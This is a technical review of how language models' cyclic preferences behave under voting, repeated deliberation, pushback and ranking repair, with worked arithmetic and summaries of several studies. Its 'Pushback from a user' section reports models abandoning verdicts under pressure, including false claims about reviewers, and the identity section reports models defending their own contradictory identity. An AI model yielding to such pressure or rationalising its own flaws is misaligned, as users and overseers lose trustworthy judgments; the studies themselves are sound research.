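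If the cycle comes from a mixture of rankings, majority voting makes it appear more often. Suppose the model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 each. Taking the majority of three votes raises each probability to 0.74, five votes raise it to 0.79, and 25 votes raise it to about 0.96. The three answers form a cycle in a third of tests with one vote per pair, but in 88% of tests with 25 votes per pair. With 25 votes, the three probabilities add up to 2.88, so no mixture of rankings could produce the majority answers, even though each individual vote came from a ranking.

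Taking the majority answer also hides this variation from the tester. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives only one sampled response, so a model's aggregate preference can look stable while individual conversations differ.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example of hardening in a task that doesn't involve preferences. When gpt-oss-120b checked coding work against written criteria, it was usually wrong on 19.8% of them. On those criteria, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% is true by definition, because the same nine answers determined which criteria were in the group, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence for it.

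Extra votes also may not help much when the answers hardly vary. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that highly correlated calls can leave little room for improvement from voting.

#### Voting on the whole set

The tester could instead ask the model to choose among all three options at once, repeat the question and take the most common answer. This involves no pairwise comparisons, so there are none to order and the result can't be a cycle. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that such a vote converges on the answer the model is most likely to give, even if the model gives it less than half the time.

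But the winner may lose a direct comparison. Suppose the model follows the ranking ABC 45% of the time, BCA 30% and CAB 25%, and always picks the top option of the ranking it is following. A wins the vote with 45%, yet the model picks C over A 55% of the time when it sees only those two. More votes make A's win more certain but don't change the preference for C over A. The model may also follow different rankings when it sees all three options. To test for part of this problem, Buchanan and Foster propose checking whether the odds between two options stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added.

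### Memory outside the model

The tester can also let past results influence which options the model compares next. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) does this with an urn of labelled balls. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and relabels the less preferred one to match the other. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears permanently. The paper presents this as a way for groups to decide, but one variant is equivalent to a single chooser with intransitive preferences.

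When one option beat each of the others with probability 2/3, it soon dominated the urn. In a simulation with 50 balls and an almost even start, it held at least 90% of the balls from round 177 onwards, except in three rounds. In another simulation, the preferences formed a cycle in which each option beat the next with probability 2/3, and all 5,000 balls started with the same label. Over 500,000 rounds, each option's share moved close to a third and mostly stayed there.

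Even in a cycle, then, the urn's starting contents don't affect where it settles. But it settles on a lottery that gives every option an equal chance, so someone who needs one option would still have to draw a ball. Without the occasional random label, every ball would eventually have the same label and the choice would never change again, but in a cycle the surviving option would depend on luck.

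Laslier and Laslier study an urn that adds a ball for the winner of each comparison and never removes or relabels any. In a cycle of three, the options' shares can circle around one third each without reaching it. Their equations imply that, near the even split, the number of balls grows by a factor of about 53,000 during one full circuit. Over a few thousand rounds, a tester would see shares that barely moved and still depended on the first few draws. If the model compares three randomly drawn options in each round instead of two, the shares converge to one third each from any start.

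A language model that reads a growing list of its past winners, and tends to favour those that have won often, might behave similarly. Its early choices would then have a lasting effect, which the tester could mistake for a settled preference.

### When the model sees its own cycle

In all the procedures above, the model compares each pair as if for the first time, so its choice probabilities never change. Showing it the record of its earlier choices can change those probabilities. In the last section's example of three flats, A is cheapest, B is largest and C has the best location. The model decided each pair by the largest difference, which produced the cycle. When shown the cycle, it can respond in at least four ways.

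| Response | What happens with the flats | Does it resolve the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Change one comparison | Reversing A over B puts B first, reversing B over C puts C first, and reversing C over A puts A first | Only if the model changes the same comparison each time |
| Adopt one criterion | Price puts A first, size puts B first and location puts C first | Only if the model adopts the same criterion each time |
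| Declare a tie | With equal weights, each flat has 6 points | Yes, but it leaves no choice |
| Repeat the last answer | The model keeps whichever flat it chose last | No |

The first two responses both produce a ranking, and either could make any of the three flats the winner. The model needs a reason for its correction that doesn't depend on the order in which the comparisons are listed, such as finding that it had overrated location. A model that simply reverses the last comparison would choose a different flat if the list began elsewhere.

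The review procedure makes this problem explicit because it requires a ranking, and no ranking agrees with all three recorded choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that when majority preferences form a cycle, any deterministic target has to break it somewhere, and the same applies here. Of the six possible rankings of A, B and C, three agree with two of the recorded choices and the other three with only one. The best three are ABC, BCA and CAB, and each has a different winner. If the record shows how often the model made each choice, the model could give up the one it made least often, but this doesn't help when the rate is 0.9 for all three.

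#### Declaring a tie

In *BlitzRank*, Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026) treat a cycle as a tie. Their method ranks documents by asking a language model to compare small groups, and it infers that A is above C if A beat B and B beat C. Documents that form a cycle go into one tier, and the tiers always form a ranking. The method stops when the comparisons establish, directly or through such a chain, how each of the top documents relates to every other document. The researchers prove that it always stops, assuming that the answer for each pair never changes.

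The method doesn't always find the tie. Suppose A beats B, and then C beats A. The method ranks C above B by inference and returns C without comparing the two directly, so it misses the cycle. This result is valid by the paper's definition, which accepts any member of the top tier. But C wins because it entered last, as in elimination. A tester who wants to know about ties has to compare every pair.

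Agrawal and colleagues interpret a cycle as a sign that the model can't consistently separate the options. This fits cycles among near-equal documents, but it fits the flats less well, since the model strongly prefers one flat in every pair and has a clear reason each time. Calling the flats tied means ignoring those preferences, and a flat still has to be chosen some other way.

#### Repeating the last answer

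Repeating the held option is the response most likely to mislead a tester. Suppose that in each round of hold and challenge, a model with the 0.9 cycle keeps its held option without a fresh comparison 95% of the time. In the other 5%, it compares the options as before and changes in half of those rounds, so the held option changes in only 2.5% of all rounds. About 78% of ten-round sessions would then show no change.

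This model's preferences are as cyclic as before. If the tester removed the record and asked about the three pairs again, the same cycle would return.

#### Arguing for each option

Advocacy doesn't need a record, because the model considers all the options together. Once it has written that A is cheap, B is large and C has a good location, it has to weigh price, size and location at once. It can no longer decide by price in one comparison and by size in another, and that switching is one cause of the cycle.

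A single choice can't contain a cycle, so the absence of one isn't evidence that deliberation has settled the model's preferences. The model might weigh price more heavily in one run and location in the next. If it draws one of several rankings for each answer, as Chawla and colleagues propose, it could write three good arguments and then follow whichever ranking it drew. The order of the arguments could also affect the choice, as the order of the options does in a pairwise question.

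### Testing whether a choice is stable

A tester can find out whether a procedure has settled anything by checking the final choice in six ways:

1. **Runs:** repeat the whole procedure with the same settings and see how often it gives the same final choice.
2. **Starting options:** repeat it with each option as the one the model holds or compares first.
3. **Orders:** change the order of the comparisons, of the options within each question, and of any record or arguments the model reads.
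4. **Rewordings:** change the wording of the question and the descriptions, but not what they mean.
5. **A further round:** continue after the procedure has stopped and see whether the choice survives.
6. **Fresh pairwise choices:** in new conversations, and in both orders, see whether the model picks the final choice over every other option more than half the time.

The tester has to decide in advance how much agreement is enough. Wasson and colleagues note that variation alone doesn't make a chooser irrational. The model with a true ranking would fail if hold and challenge had to end on the same option in 90% of runs.

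Elimination on our cycle passes the first test and fails the second. If choices are certain and the tester always starts with A against B, 20 runs out of 20 end with C. Starting with B against C gives A every time, and starting with C against A gives B every time. The same happens in a weaker form when each choice has probability 0.9:

| First comparison, then last to enter | Most common result in the cycle | Most common result with the ranking A, B, C |
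|---|---|---|
| A against B, then C | C, 82% | A, 81% |
| B against C, then A | A, 82% | A, 90% |
| C against A, then B | B, 82% | A, 81% |

A tester has to vary the starting pair to distinguish a cyclic model from one with a ranking. In the first row alone, the cyclic model looks slightly more consistent, and repeating the procedure a thousand times from the same start will only confirm this. When the starting pair changes, A stays in first place only for the model with a ranking. The tester also has to report the results for each start separately, because pooling them would give each option in the cycle a third of the wins and make the model look random.

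Hold and challenge fails in the opposite way. After a few rounds in a cycle, the shares are the same from every starting option, so the second test detects no difference. The problem shows up only in the first test, where two runs with identical settings agree just a third of the time.

An extra round detects a model that stopped by luck, but not one that just repeats its last answer. To tell these cases apart, the tester can run the extra round twice, once with the record of the model's earlier choices and once without it. If the model sticks with its choice only when it can see that record, it is doing so because of the record.

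The last test is the hardest. If the original pairwise choices form a cycle among the best options, each of them loses to another, so none can pass unless deliberation has changed the model's preferences. A change made within one conversation usually won't carry over to a new one. A model that chose among the flats by deciding to judge on price may return to its old cycle once that decision is no longer in its context.

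The tester can therefore repeat the fresh comparisons with the chosen criterion included in the question. If the model now picks A over both B and C, the criterion is enough to produce a consistent choice. The tester can use the tests on runs, starting options and orders to check separately whether the model would choose that criterion again. If it adopts price when the record begins with A and location when it begins with C, the order of the record still determines which flat it chooses.

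## What experiments show about repeated deliberation

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test of whether repeated deliberation settles intransitive preferences in language models. Such a test would take a model whose pairwise choices form a known cycle, have it reconsider over several rounds from different starting options, and check whether it always ended with the same choice.

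Repeated deliberation aims at what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by revising their principles and their judgements about cases until the two no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents algorithms that apply this idea to language models and links it to greater accuracy and truthfulness. But accuracy requires a correct answer, and a choice among three flats may not have one. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares reaching equilibrium with training, in which human feedback refines what a model learned from raw text. Unlike training, deliberation doesn't change the model, only what it reads before it answers.

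Other experiments have tested parts of the procedure, such as how models treat an option they already hold and how they respond to a challenge.

### Models that revise their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted new versions, tried them in test conversations, and then either adopted one or declared that it had finished. Each model had nine runs, three under each of these instructions: do whatever you like, make yourself happier, or make yourself better.

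| Model | Runs in which it declared it had finished | Drafts it didn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% |

Most of the other runs continued to a limit of 20 rounds. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still didn't stop editing. Many of its later changes were cosmetic. Between versions 49 and 50, for example, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" became "Dynamic", while the structure stayed the same. A model can therefore keep editing without any important change in its preferences.

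A model's declaration that it has finished doesn't prove that its choice is stable. The declaration ended the run, so we don't know whether the prompt would have changed in another round. Stopping also depended on the instruction. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 runs when the instruction let them do whatever they liked and explicitly allowed them to stop at once, but in only seven of 18 when it told them to improve themselves.

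The drafts resemble the challengers in hold and challenge, and the current prompt resembles the held option. On this reading, Opus usually kept the current prompt and GPT-4o almost never did. But the comparison is imperfect, because a draft could lose to another draft from the same round instead of to the current prompt.

The three runs per instruction give some evidence on whether a model stops consistently. Every run started from an empty prompt, so they can't show whether the model would reach a similar prompt from a different starting point. A tester could check this by starting each model from another model's final prompt.

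### An advantage for the option already in place

In hold and challenge, the model may favour the held option just because it is the current one. A study described in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) suggests that this bias can be large. Researchers tested 11 language models on more than 7,500 questions about topics such as cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. Each question went to at least six of the models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

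Answering "yes" to a plan already in place keeps things as they are, as does answering "no" to a new plan. The models therefore favoured the status quo 70% and 66% of the time, or 68% on average. If a model has the same bias in hold and challenge, it keeps the held option 68% of the time when it is otherwise indifferent, which is equivalent to adding about 0.75 to that option's logit.

In the cycle from the last section, where each preference has probability 0.9, the held option would then change in 43% of rounds instead of 50%. The model would still go around the cycle, but a tester who stops once an option has survived four rounds in a row would stop after about 20 rounds on average instead of 30. The bias can also help a consistent model. The model with the ranking A, B, C from the same section would hold A 89% of the time in the long run instead of 82%.

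A much stronger bias toward the held option would make the two models hard to tell apart. If an indifferent model kept its held option 98% of the time, the cyclic model would never switch in 44% of ten-round sessions. The consistent model, starting with C, would fail to reach A in 45% of them. With enough rounds, the consistent model would reach A, while the cyclic model would keep switching.

These calculations assume that the bias carries over from policy advice to repeated choices, which no one has shown. Abandoning a real plan has drawbacks that changing an answer in an experiment does not, so it can be sensible to favour a plan already in place. A tester can measure the bias directly with a method from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), by marking one of two options as the status quo, then asking again with the other marked. If the model prefers the marked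 option both times, its choice depends on the mark.

The Waterloo result is a reason to test different starting options. It doesn't show what happens over several rounds or whether the models' preferences contained cycles.

### Identities that models prefer once they have them

A model can also find an option more attractive because its instructions describe that option as part of the model. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on AI identity, reports an experiment in which models were given an identity in their system prompt and rated how much they would like to switch to each of several others. One identity contained deliberate contradictions, and the models consistently gave it low ratings.

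A follow-up experiment tested five models with contradictory versions of six identities, in different combinations. On average, the models rated every coherent identity above its contradictory version. But when a contradictory identity was in the system prompt, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of a contradictory identity and a set of alternatives, and the second highest in the other 12.

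GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this effect, because they preferred the identity they were given in all 48 combinations. Grok sometimes criticised the contradictions in other identities while describing its own contradictory one as consistent. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did this less often. Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own identity, but sometimes reinterpreted them as honest uncertainty or dismissed them as planted by the experimenter.

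"Contradictory" here describes the text of an identity, not a cycle of choices. The models also rated the alternatives only once, so this wasn't repeated deliberation. But the result shows how an option can look stable even if a model wouldn't choose it from a neutral position. If a model prefers whichever of A, B and C it currently holds, every further round will confirm its choice, but the final choice will depend on which option it started with.

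Testing different starting options would reveal this problem, but testing a further round would not. A tester should also ask for a fresh choice without telling the model which option it holds. In the follow-up experiment, the coherent identities still had higher average ratings when the system prompt contained only a minimal description.

### Pushback from a user

A challenge can be a new option to compare or pressure to give up an answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured how pressure affected nine models' judgments, such as whether a text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, or whether a response was safe.

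The researchers first repeated each question without challenging the verdict, sometimes adding random characters to the instructions or reversing the order of two opposing arguments. On average, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. They then challenged the original verdicts for ten turns. Some challenges were scripted and expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to expert authority, or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In other conversations, a second language model wrote each challenge in response to the judge's statements.

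The paper reports that 25% to 71% of verdicts changed under scripted pressure, and 62% to 91% changed when another model tried to change them. These ranges match the paper's averages for different judging tasks, although it presents them as rates for models. For example, the false claim about reviewers changed 25% of yes-or-no verdicts on toxicity and 71% of yes-or-no verdicts on whether an AI had written a text. Averaged over tasks and all six forms of pressure, the rates for individual models ranged from 19% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning to 58% for GPT-5.

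The highest figures, 62% to 91%, also need care because they may include every verdict that any of three persuading models changed. At the tenth turn, only 54.5% of yes-or-no verdicts and 44.5% of verdicts on a five-point scale differed from the original under pressure from a persuading model. The researchers also selected borderline cases. On an ordinary sample of one safety task, scripted pressure changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, although the persuading models were just as effective.

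#### Ten turns are not ten independent tests

Under the first three kinds of scripted pressure, the models kept about 80% of their verdicts, and this share barely changed after the second turn. If each turn had an independent 20% chance of changing a verdict, only 11% of verdicts would have stayed the same through all ten turns. The later turns therefore added little information about which verdicts were stable.

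One explanation is that only some verdicts are easy to change. Another is that a model tends to repeat its last answer. Either would produce a flat line after the first few turns, so a tester who sees one can't conclude that the model has reconsidered ten times and reached the same answer each time.

*Jagged Judges* has no condition in which a model reviews its verdict without being challenged. The repetitions without pressure were separate attempts, and every later turn in a conversation contained a challenge. The closest condition to neutral reconsideration is mild doubt, which changed 14% of yes-or-no verdicts on the first turn and 27% by the tenth. The paper also cites work by Kim and colleagues in which a model's distribution of answers could shift over the first few repetitions of a question before settling. But a settled distribution can still be split evenly among three options.

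#### Arguments and correct answers

On tasks with correct answers, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were for the worse, compared with 70% under pressure from a persuading model. The researchers conclude that the models' tendency to agree outweighs accurate reassessment. However, these percentages depend on how often the original verdicts were right. On a yes-or-no question, a judge that is initially right 60% of the time and changes its verdicts at random will make 60% of its changes for the worse. Such changes lower its accuracy, but they don't show that pressure overturns correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones.

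Preferences usually have no correct answer to check against, so a tester can argue for B when the model prefers A, then for A when it prefers B. If the model switches both times, the argument determines its choice.

The researchers also had three models argue against their own verdicts, which is close to debating themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 69%, but Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19%. These arguments were one-sided, unlike those in the advocacy procedure, so advocacy may change verdicts less often.

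Reasoning may make verdicts harder to change. Grok-4.1 kept 65% of its verdicts on average with reasoning off and 81% with it on, and the three judges that reasoned were also the three that changed their verdicts least. But the study started every conversation from the model's own verdict and never from the opposite one, so it tests whether a verdict survives another round under pressure but not whether it depends on the starting option.

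### Trades that return to the start

A money pump tests a sequence of choices. In *Dutch books and money pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) looked at how a trader could exploit language models. According to Andrews, they observed that models' intransitive preferences expose them to money pumps, and their inconsistent probabilities to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, a model that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5 would pay $1.10 for two bets that together always return $1.

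In theory, a tester can construct a money pump from any three choices that form a cycle. But the model may not pay for all three trades, especially if it can see the earlier ones. Losses alone don't show that its preferences are cyclic, because a model that chooses at random will also pay for some trades.

Suppose a trader offers each kind of model the swaps from the earlier money pump (A to C, C to B and B to A) for 1 unit each, too little to affect the choice. The trader repeats each offer, in a new conversation, until the model accepts. The table gives the average payment per offer in this direction and in the opposite one.

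| Model | A to C to B to A | A to B to C to A |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, each with probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ranking A, B, C, each pair with probability 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Coin flip for every offer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepts every offer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the model ranks the options, at least one of the three trades goes to an option it doesn't prefer. It accepts that trade at most half the time, so the trade takes at least two offers on average. The other two trades take at least one offer each, so the trader needs at least four offers on average to collect three payments, and the average payment per offer can't exceed 0.75. For a mixture of rankings, the three acceptance probabilities add up to at most 2, which limits the average payment per offer to 2/3.

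These limits don't apply to a model that simply tends to accept offers, as the last row shows, so the tester has to run the trades in both directions and look for a high rate in only one.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) studied sequences of choices by having Claude models move among four virtual rooms. Each room had messages on one theme: topics the models had said they liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. The experiment assigned themes to rooms at random in each session and sometimes attached costs and rewards to the choices. The models' stated preferences generally matched their behaviour, though more clearly for some models and conditions than others.

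This is evidence that a preference can persist over repeated choices. But the models saw a record of their recent actions at every step, so they may have been continuing a pattern. Trading off costs against preferred topics is also different from returning to the original option at a loss. A money pump experiment that showed the record in some sessions and hid it in others would test whether models accept such a loss and whether seeing the record affects their choices.

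### A direct experiment

The tester first needs some real cycles. Fifty options form 19,600 triples, so even if only 2% are cyclic, there will be 392 to choose from. Many will have choice probabilities close to one half, so the tester should keep about 20 in which the model makes each choice at least 75% of the time, averaged over both presentation orders. The tester should then confirm each cycle with a second set of answers, because picking the strongest cycles from noisy data makes them look stronger than they are.

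The experiment also needs 20 triples with a clear ranking and 20 near-ties. If the same procedure produces equally stable choices for all three groups, the stability probably comes from the procedure. A few triples with known answers, such as cities ranked by population, would show whether deliberation also corrects mistakes.

The main procedure is ten rounds of hold and challenge, in which the model compares the option it holds with a challenger. The model starts with each option equally often, and the tester draws each challenger at random and varies its position in the question. The tester uses neutral wording to tell the model to compare the two options again and either keep or change its choice. The tester can study pushback separately, with arguments of the same length for each option.

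The most important control varies what the model sees about its earlier choices:

| Condition | What the model sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Two unmarked options in a new conversation | Preferences without a held option |
| Marked option | The same options, with one marked as the current choice | The advantage of being in place |
| True record | Its earlier choices and reasons in this session | The combined effect of deliberation and repetition |
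| False record | A record from another session, in which it held a different option | Whether it follows a choice it didn't make |

With three starting options, four wordings and ten runs of each combination, every triple needs 120 sessions per condition. At ten rounds per session, that is 1,200 calls, or 96,000 for 20 cyclic triples and four conditions. Each starting option then has 40 sessions per triple and condition, so the standard error of a final choice's share is at most 8 percentage points. The comparison triples would require more calls, but the tester could run them with fewer wordings.

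Some runs will end on the same option by chance, even if deliberation has no effect. The tester can estimate how often this happens by simulating ten rounds from each start, using the choice probabilities from the first condition. If all three links of the cycle have probability 0.9, two runs should agree about a third of the time, compared with 69% in the long run for the equally decisive ranking in the last section. Agreement well above the simulated rate would show that the record or the repeated reasoning has an effect.

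After the last round, the tester should ask the model to compare its final choice with the other two in new conversations, once without any context and once with the criterion it gave for its decision. The pattern of results can then distinguish several explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The final choice varies as much as in the simulation | Deliberation hasn't changed the preferences |
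| The model keeps its starting option and also follows the false record | It is repeating what the record says |
| Every start leads to the same option, but the cycle returns in new conversations | Deliberation settles the choice only while the model can see its earlier reasoning |
| The cycle returns without the criterion but disappears with it | The criterion is what makes the choice consistent |
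| Every start leads to the same option, which also wins the new comparisons without any context | The choice is stable for these options and wordings |

The same sessions can test the other procedures with little extra work. For review, the tester starts the list of recorded choices with a different one each time. For advocacy, the model argues for the options in every possible order. If the model's final choice changes with the order, the procedure has not resolved the cycle, because the choice depends on how the tester presents the material.

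## Repairing inconsistent choices by calculation or training

A tester who needs a ranking can calculate one from choices that contain cycles, with no further calls to the model, or train the model to make fewer inconsistent choices. Neither method requires the model to deliberate. The calculation gives the same ranking every time from the same answers, so deliberation is worth the extra computation only if it provides more than a stable result.

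### Three ways to calculate a ranking

Suppose a tester asks a model about each pair of four options 100 times, half in each order, and gets these answers:

| Majority choice | Answers for and against |
|---|---|
| A over B | 55 to 45 |
| B over C | 60 to 40 |
| C over A | 90 to 10 |
| A over D | 60 to 40 |
| B over D | 60 to 40 |
| D over C | 55 to 45 |

These are the same majority choices as in the earlier four-option example where D beats C, so all four options belong to the top cycle.

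The simplest method counts the pairs each option won. A and B won two each, and C and D won one each, so A and B tie for first place. The count ignores the size of the majorities, so A's narrow win over B counts as much as C's 90 to 10 win over A.

Bradley–Terry scores use the size of the majorities. They are fitted to match each option's total wins, which are 125 out of 300 for A, 165 for B, 175 for C and 135 for D. The scores are about 0.25 for C, 0.15 for B, −0.15 for D and −0.25 for A. When every pair has the same number of answers, as here, the scores depend only on how often each option won, regardless of which options it beat, so the ranking always matches the Borda count. The scores predict that the model picks C over A only 62% of the time, and C over B slightly more than half the time, although the model actually prefers B to C.

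The third method looks for the ranking that reverses the fewest majority choices. Every cycle in the example includes the choice of C over A, so reversing that one choice removes them all and gives the ranking A, B, D, C. But this discards the model's clearest preference. The ranking disagrees with 300 of the 600 answers, as many as we would expect from a random order.

A variant of this method chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. It reverses the two 55 to 45 choices instead and ranks the options B, C, A, D.

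| Method | Ranking | Majority choices reversed | Answers it disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | A and B tied, then C and D tied | 1, with 2 left as ties | 210 of 400, ignoring tied pairs |
| Bradley–Terry | C, B, D, A | 4 | 280 of 600 |
| Fewest choices reversed | A, B, D, C | 1 | 300 of 600 |
| Fewest answers contradicted | B, C, A, D | 2 | 240 of 600 |

A, B and C, the three options that the Uncovered-Choice Rule left in this example, each come first in one of the last three rows. Which of them comes first depends on the rule the tester chooses as well as the answers.

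The methods agree more often when one option beats every other. Counting wins and both forms of reversal always put such an option first. Bradley–Terry may not, because an option that wins every pair 51 to 49 can score lower than one that loses to it but beats the rest 90 to 10.

None of the methods can resolve the earlier cycle of three options in which each preference has probability 0.9. The win counts tie, the Bradley–Terry scores are equal, and three different rankings tie, each reversing one choice. A tester who saw only the equal scores would think the model was indifferent among the options.

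The methods can also disagree because the tester hasn't asked about every pair. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. If we score each option by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, B and C tie because each won once and lost once. Bradley–Terry ranks B above C because it also uses the strength of their opponents. Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after each result, so they depend on the order of the results. If A beats both B and C, Elo gives the higher rating to whichever lost second.

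### Fewer ties and finer scores

Some of the inconsistency that these methods repair can come from how a tester combines the model's answers. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge answers to questions, both by scoring each answer and by comparing two at a time. They attribute conflicts between the scores and the comparisons to coarse scores, and most violations of transitivity to ambiguous ties.

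A five-point scale can give the same score to answers that the judge doesn't consider equally good. In one example from TrustJudge, the judge gives a score of 3 with probability 0.62 and 4 with probability 0.38. The usual method records 3, while TrustJudge records the average, 3.38. TrustJudge also has the judge score answers on a 100-point scale, then converts the scores back to the five-point scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs in which the scores conflicted with the judge's direct comparison of the two answers fell from 23.3% to 14.9%.

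For comparisons, the usual method is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds each verdict's probabilities across the two orders and chooses the verdict with the largest total. Suppose the judge picks X with probability 0.5 and Y with 0.3 in one order, then X with 0.4 and Y with 0.45 in the other, with the remaining probability in each order going to a tie. The usual method records a tie because the most likely verdict is X in the first order and Y in the second. TrustJudge chooses X, which has a total of 0.9 against 0.75 for Y.

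The table shows the results before and after this change. A violation can be a cycle or an inconsistency that involves ties.

| Judge | Sets of five answers with a violation | Verdicts that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

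Wang and colleagues presented this work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and describe it as improving consistency without losing accuracy. But the results don't show how many strict cycles disappeared, because most of the original violations involved ties. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from breaking ties. When the reference names a winner, a tie counts as a wrong answer, so even breaking ties at random would turn some wrong answers into right ones.

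In a smaller test, the judges compared answers on factual accuracy, coherence or helpfulness alone. Llama 3.1 70B still violated transitivity in 18.3% of triples on average, and in 5.5% with TrustJudge. Asking about one criterion at a time therefore doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, even with TrustJudge, because TrustJudge still decides each pair separately.

### Combining judges and removing cycles

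Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, guarantee a ranking by removing the remaining cycles. Their method, PGED, combines the choices of several judges in a graph. In each pair, an arrow runs from the preferred answer to the other, weighted by the net strength of the preference. PGED then removes the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that leaves no cycles. In the example above, it would remove the arrows for A over B and D over C, giving the ranking B, C, A, D. Finding the best set to remove quickly becomes too slow as the number of options grows, so PGED uses an approximation.

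An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), reports that when GPT-4o compared ten answers to the same question, its choices contained a cycle for 64% of coding questions and 38% of maths questions. Ten answers form 120 triples, so a few errors are enough to produce a cycle. PGED removes all cycles by design, so its effect on accuracy is the informative result.

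To test this, the researchers had judges choose the best of ten answers from Qwen2 72B. The table shows the average score of the chosen answers over five benchmarks.

| Judges | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| The three small judges together | 54.9 | 56.1 |

Combining the three small judges raised the score at least two points above that of any single judge, while removing cycles from the combined graph added only 1.2 points. The graph method also did better than a simple count of the three judges' votes, which scored 53.7.

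The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of removing cycles. PGED ranks each answer by how many others it can reach by following the arrows, and it breaks ties by label. Answers in the same cycle can all reach one another, so they tie. If the version that keeps the cycles uses the same rule, it orders those answers by label alone, and almost any sensible way of separating them could improve the ranking.

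Hu and colleagues also prove that their approach can recover the true order if one exists and each judge independently reverses each true preference with the same probability, below one half. With ten strictly ranked answers and judges that reverse 20% of preferences, we would need 167 judges under their formula to guarantee a 95% chance of success. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover three judges that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, because their errors aren't independent.

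### Training on repaired choices

Calculation repairs one set of answers but leaves the model unchanged, while training could make the model's future choices more consistent. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing inconsistent examples from a judge model's training data does this.

They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 models in both orders, then trained the smaller Qwen2.5 7B to imitate its verdicts. Before training, they looked for groups of answers in which a chain of preferences led from each answer to every other. They ranked the answers in each group by wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking, about 20% of the data. In the four-option example, this procedure would keep A over D, B over C and B over D, but discard the two close choices and the model's clearest preference, C over A.

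The researchers then tested the judges on answers from seven other models. The share of answers that belonged to an inconsistent group fell from 64.3% with the full data to 50.5% with the filtered data. Discarding a random 20% had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts they removed. These percentages count answers in inconsistent groups, not cycles. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, all seven belong to one inconsistent group and the rate is 100%.

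Accuracy, measured by agreement with people, hardly changed. It rose from 66.5% to 67.1% on average, or about four more of the roughly 650 questions. Qwen2.5-Max was less consistent than the filtered judge, with 68.0% of its answers in inconsistent groups, but it agreed with people more often, at 68.9%.

Liu and colleagues took people's comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of them to simulate errors. They then repaired the data by calculating a ranking for each set of summaries from wins and losses and generating new comparisons that followed this ranking. They trained Llama 3 8B on the new comparisons.

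| Version of Llama 3 8B | Sets of five without a cycle | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| Trained on the flipped data | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on the repaired data | 95.4% | 70.1% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, even though the data contained deliberate errors. The repair made choices more consistent but no more accurate. The repair also doubled the number of comparisons. With equal amounts of data, it still raised the share of sets without a cycle from 92.4% to 96.3%, but it lowered agreement with people from 71.3% to 69.1%.

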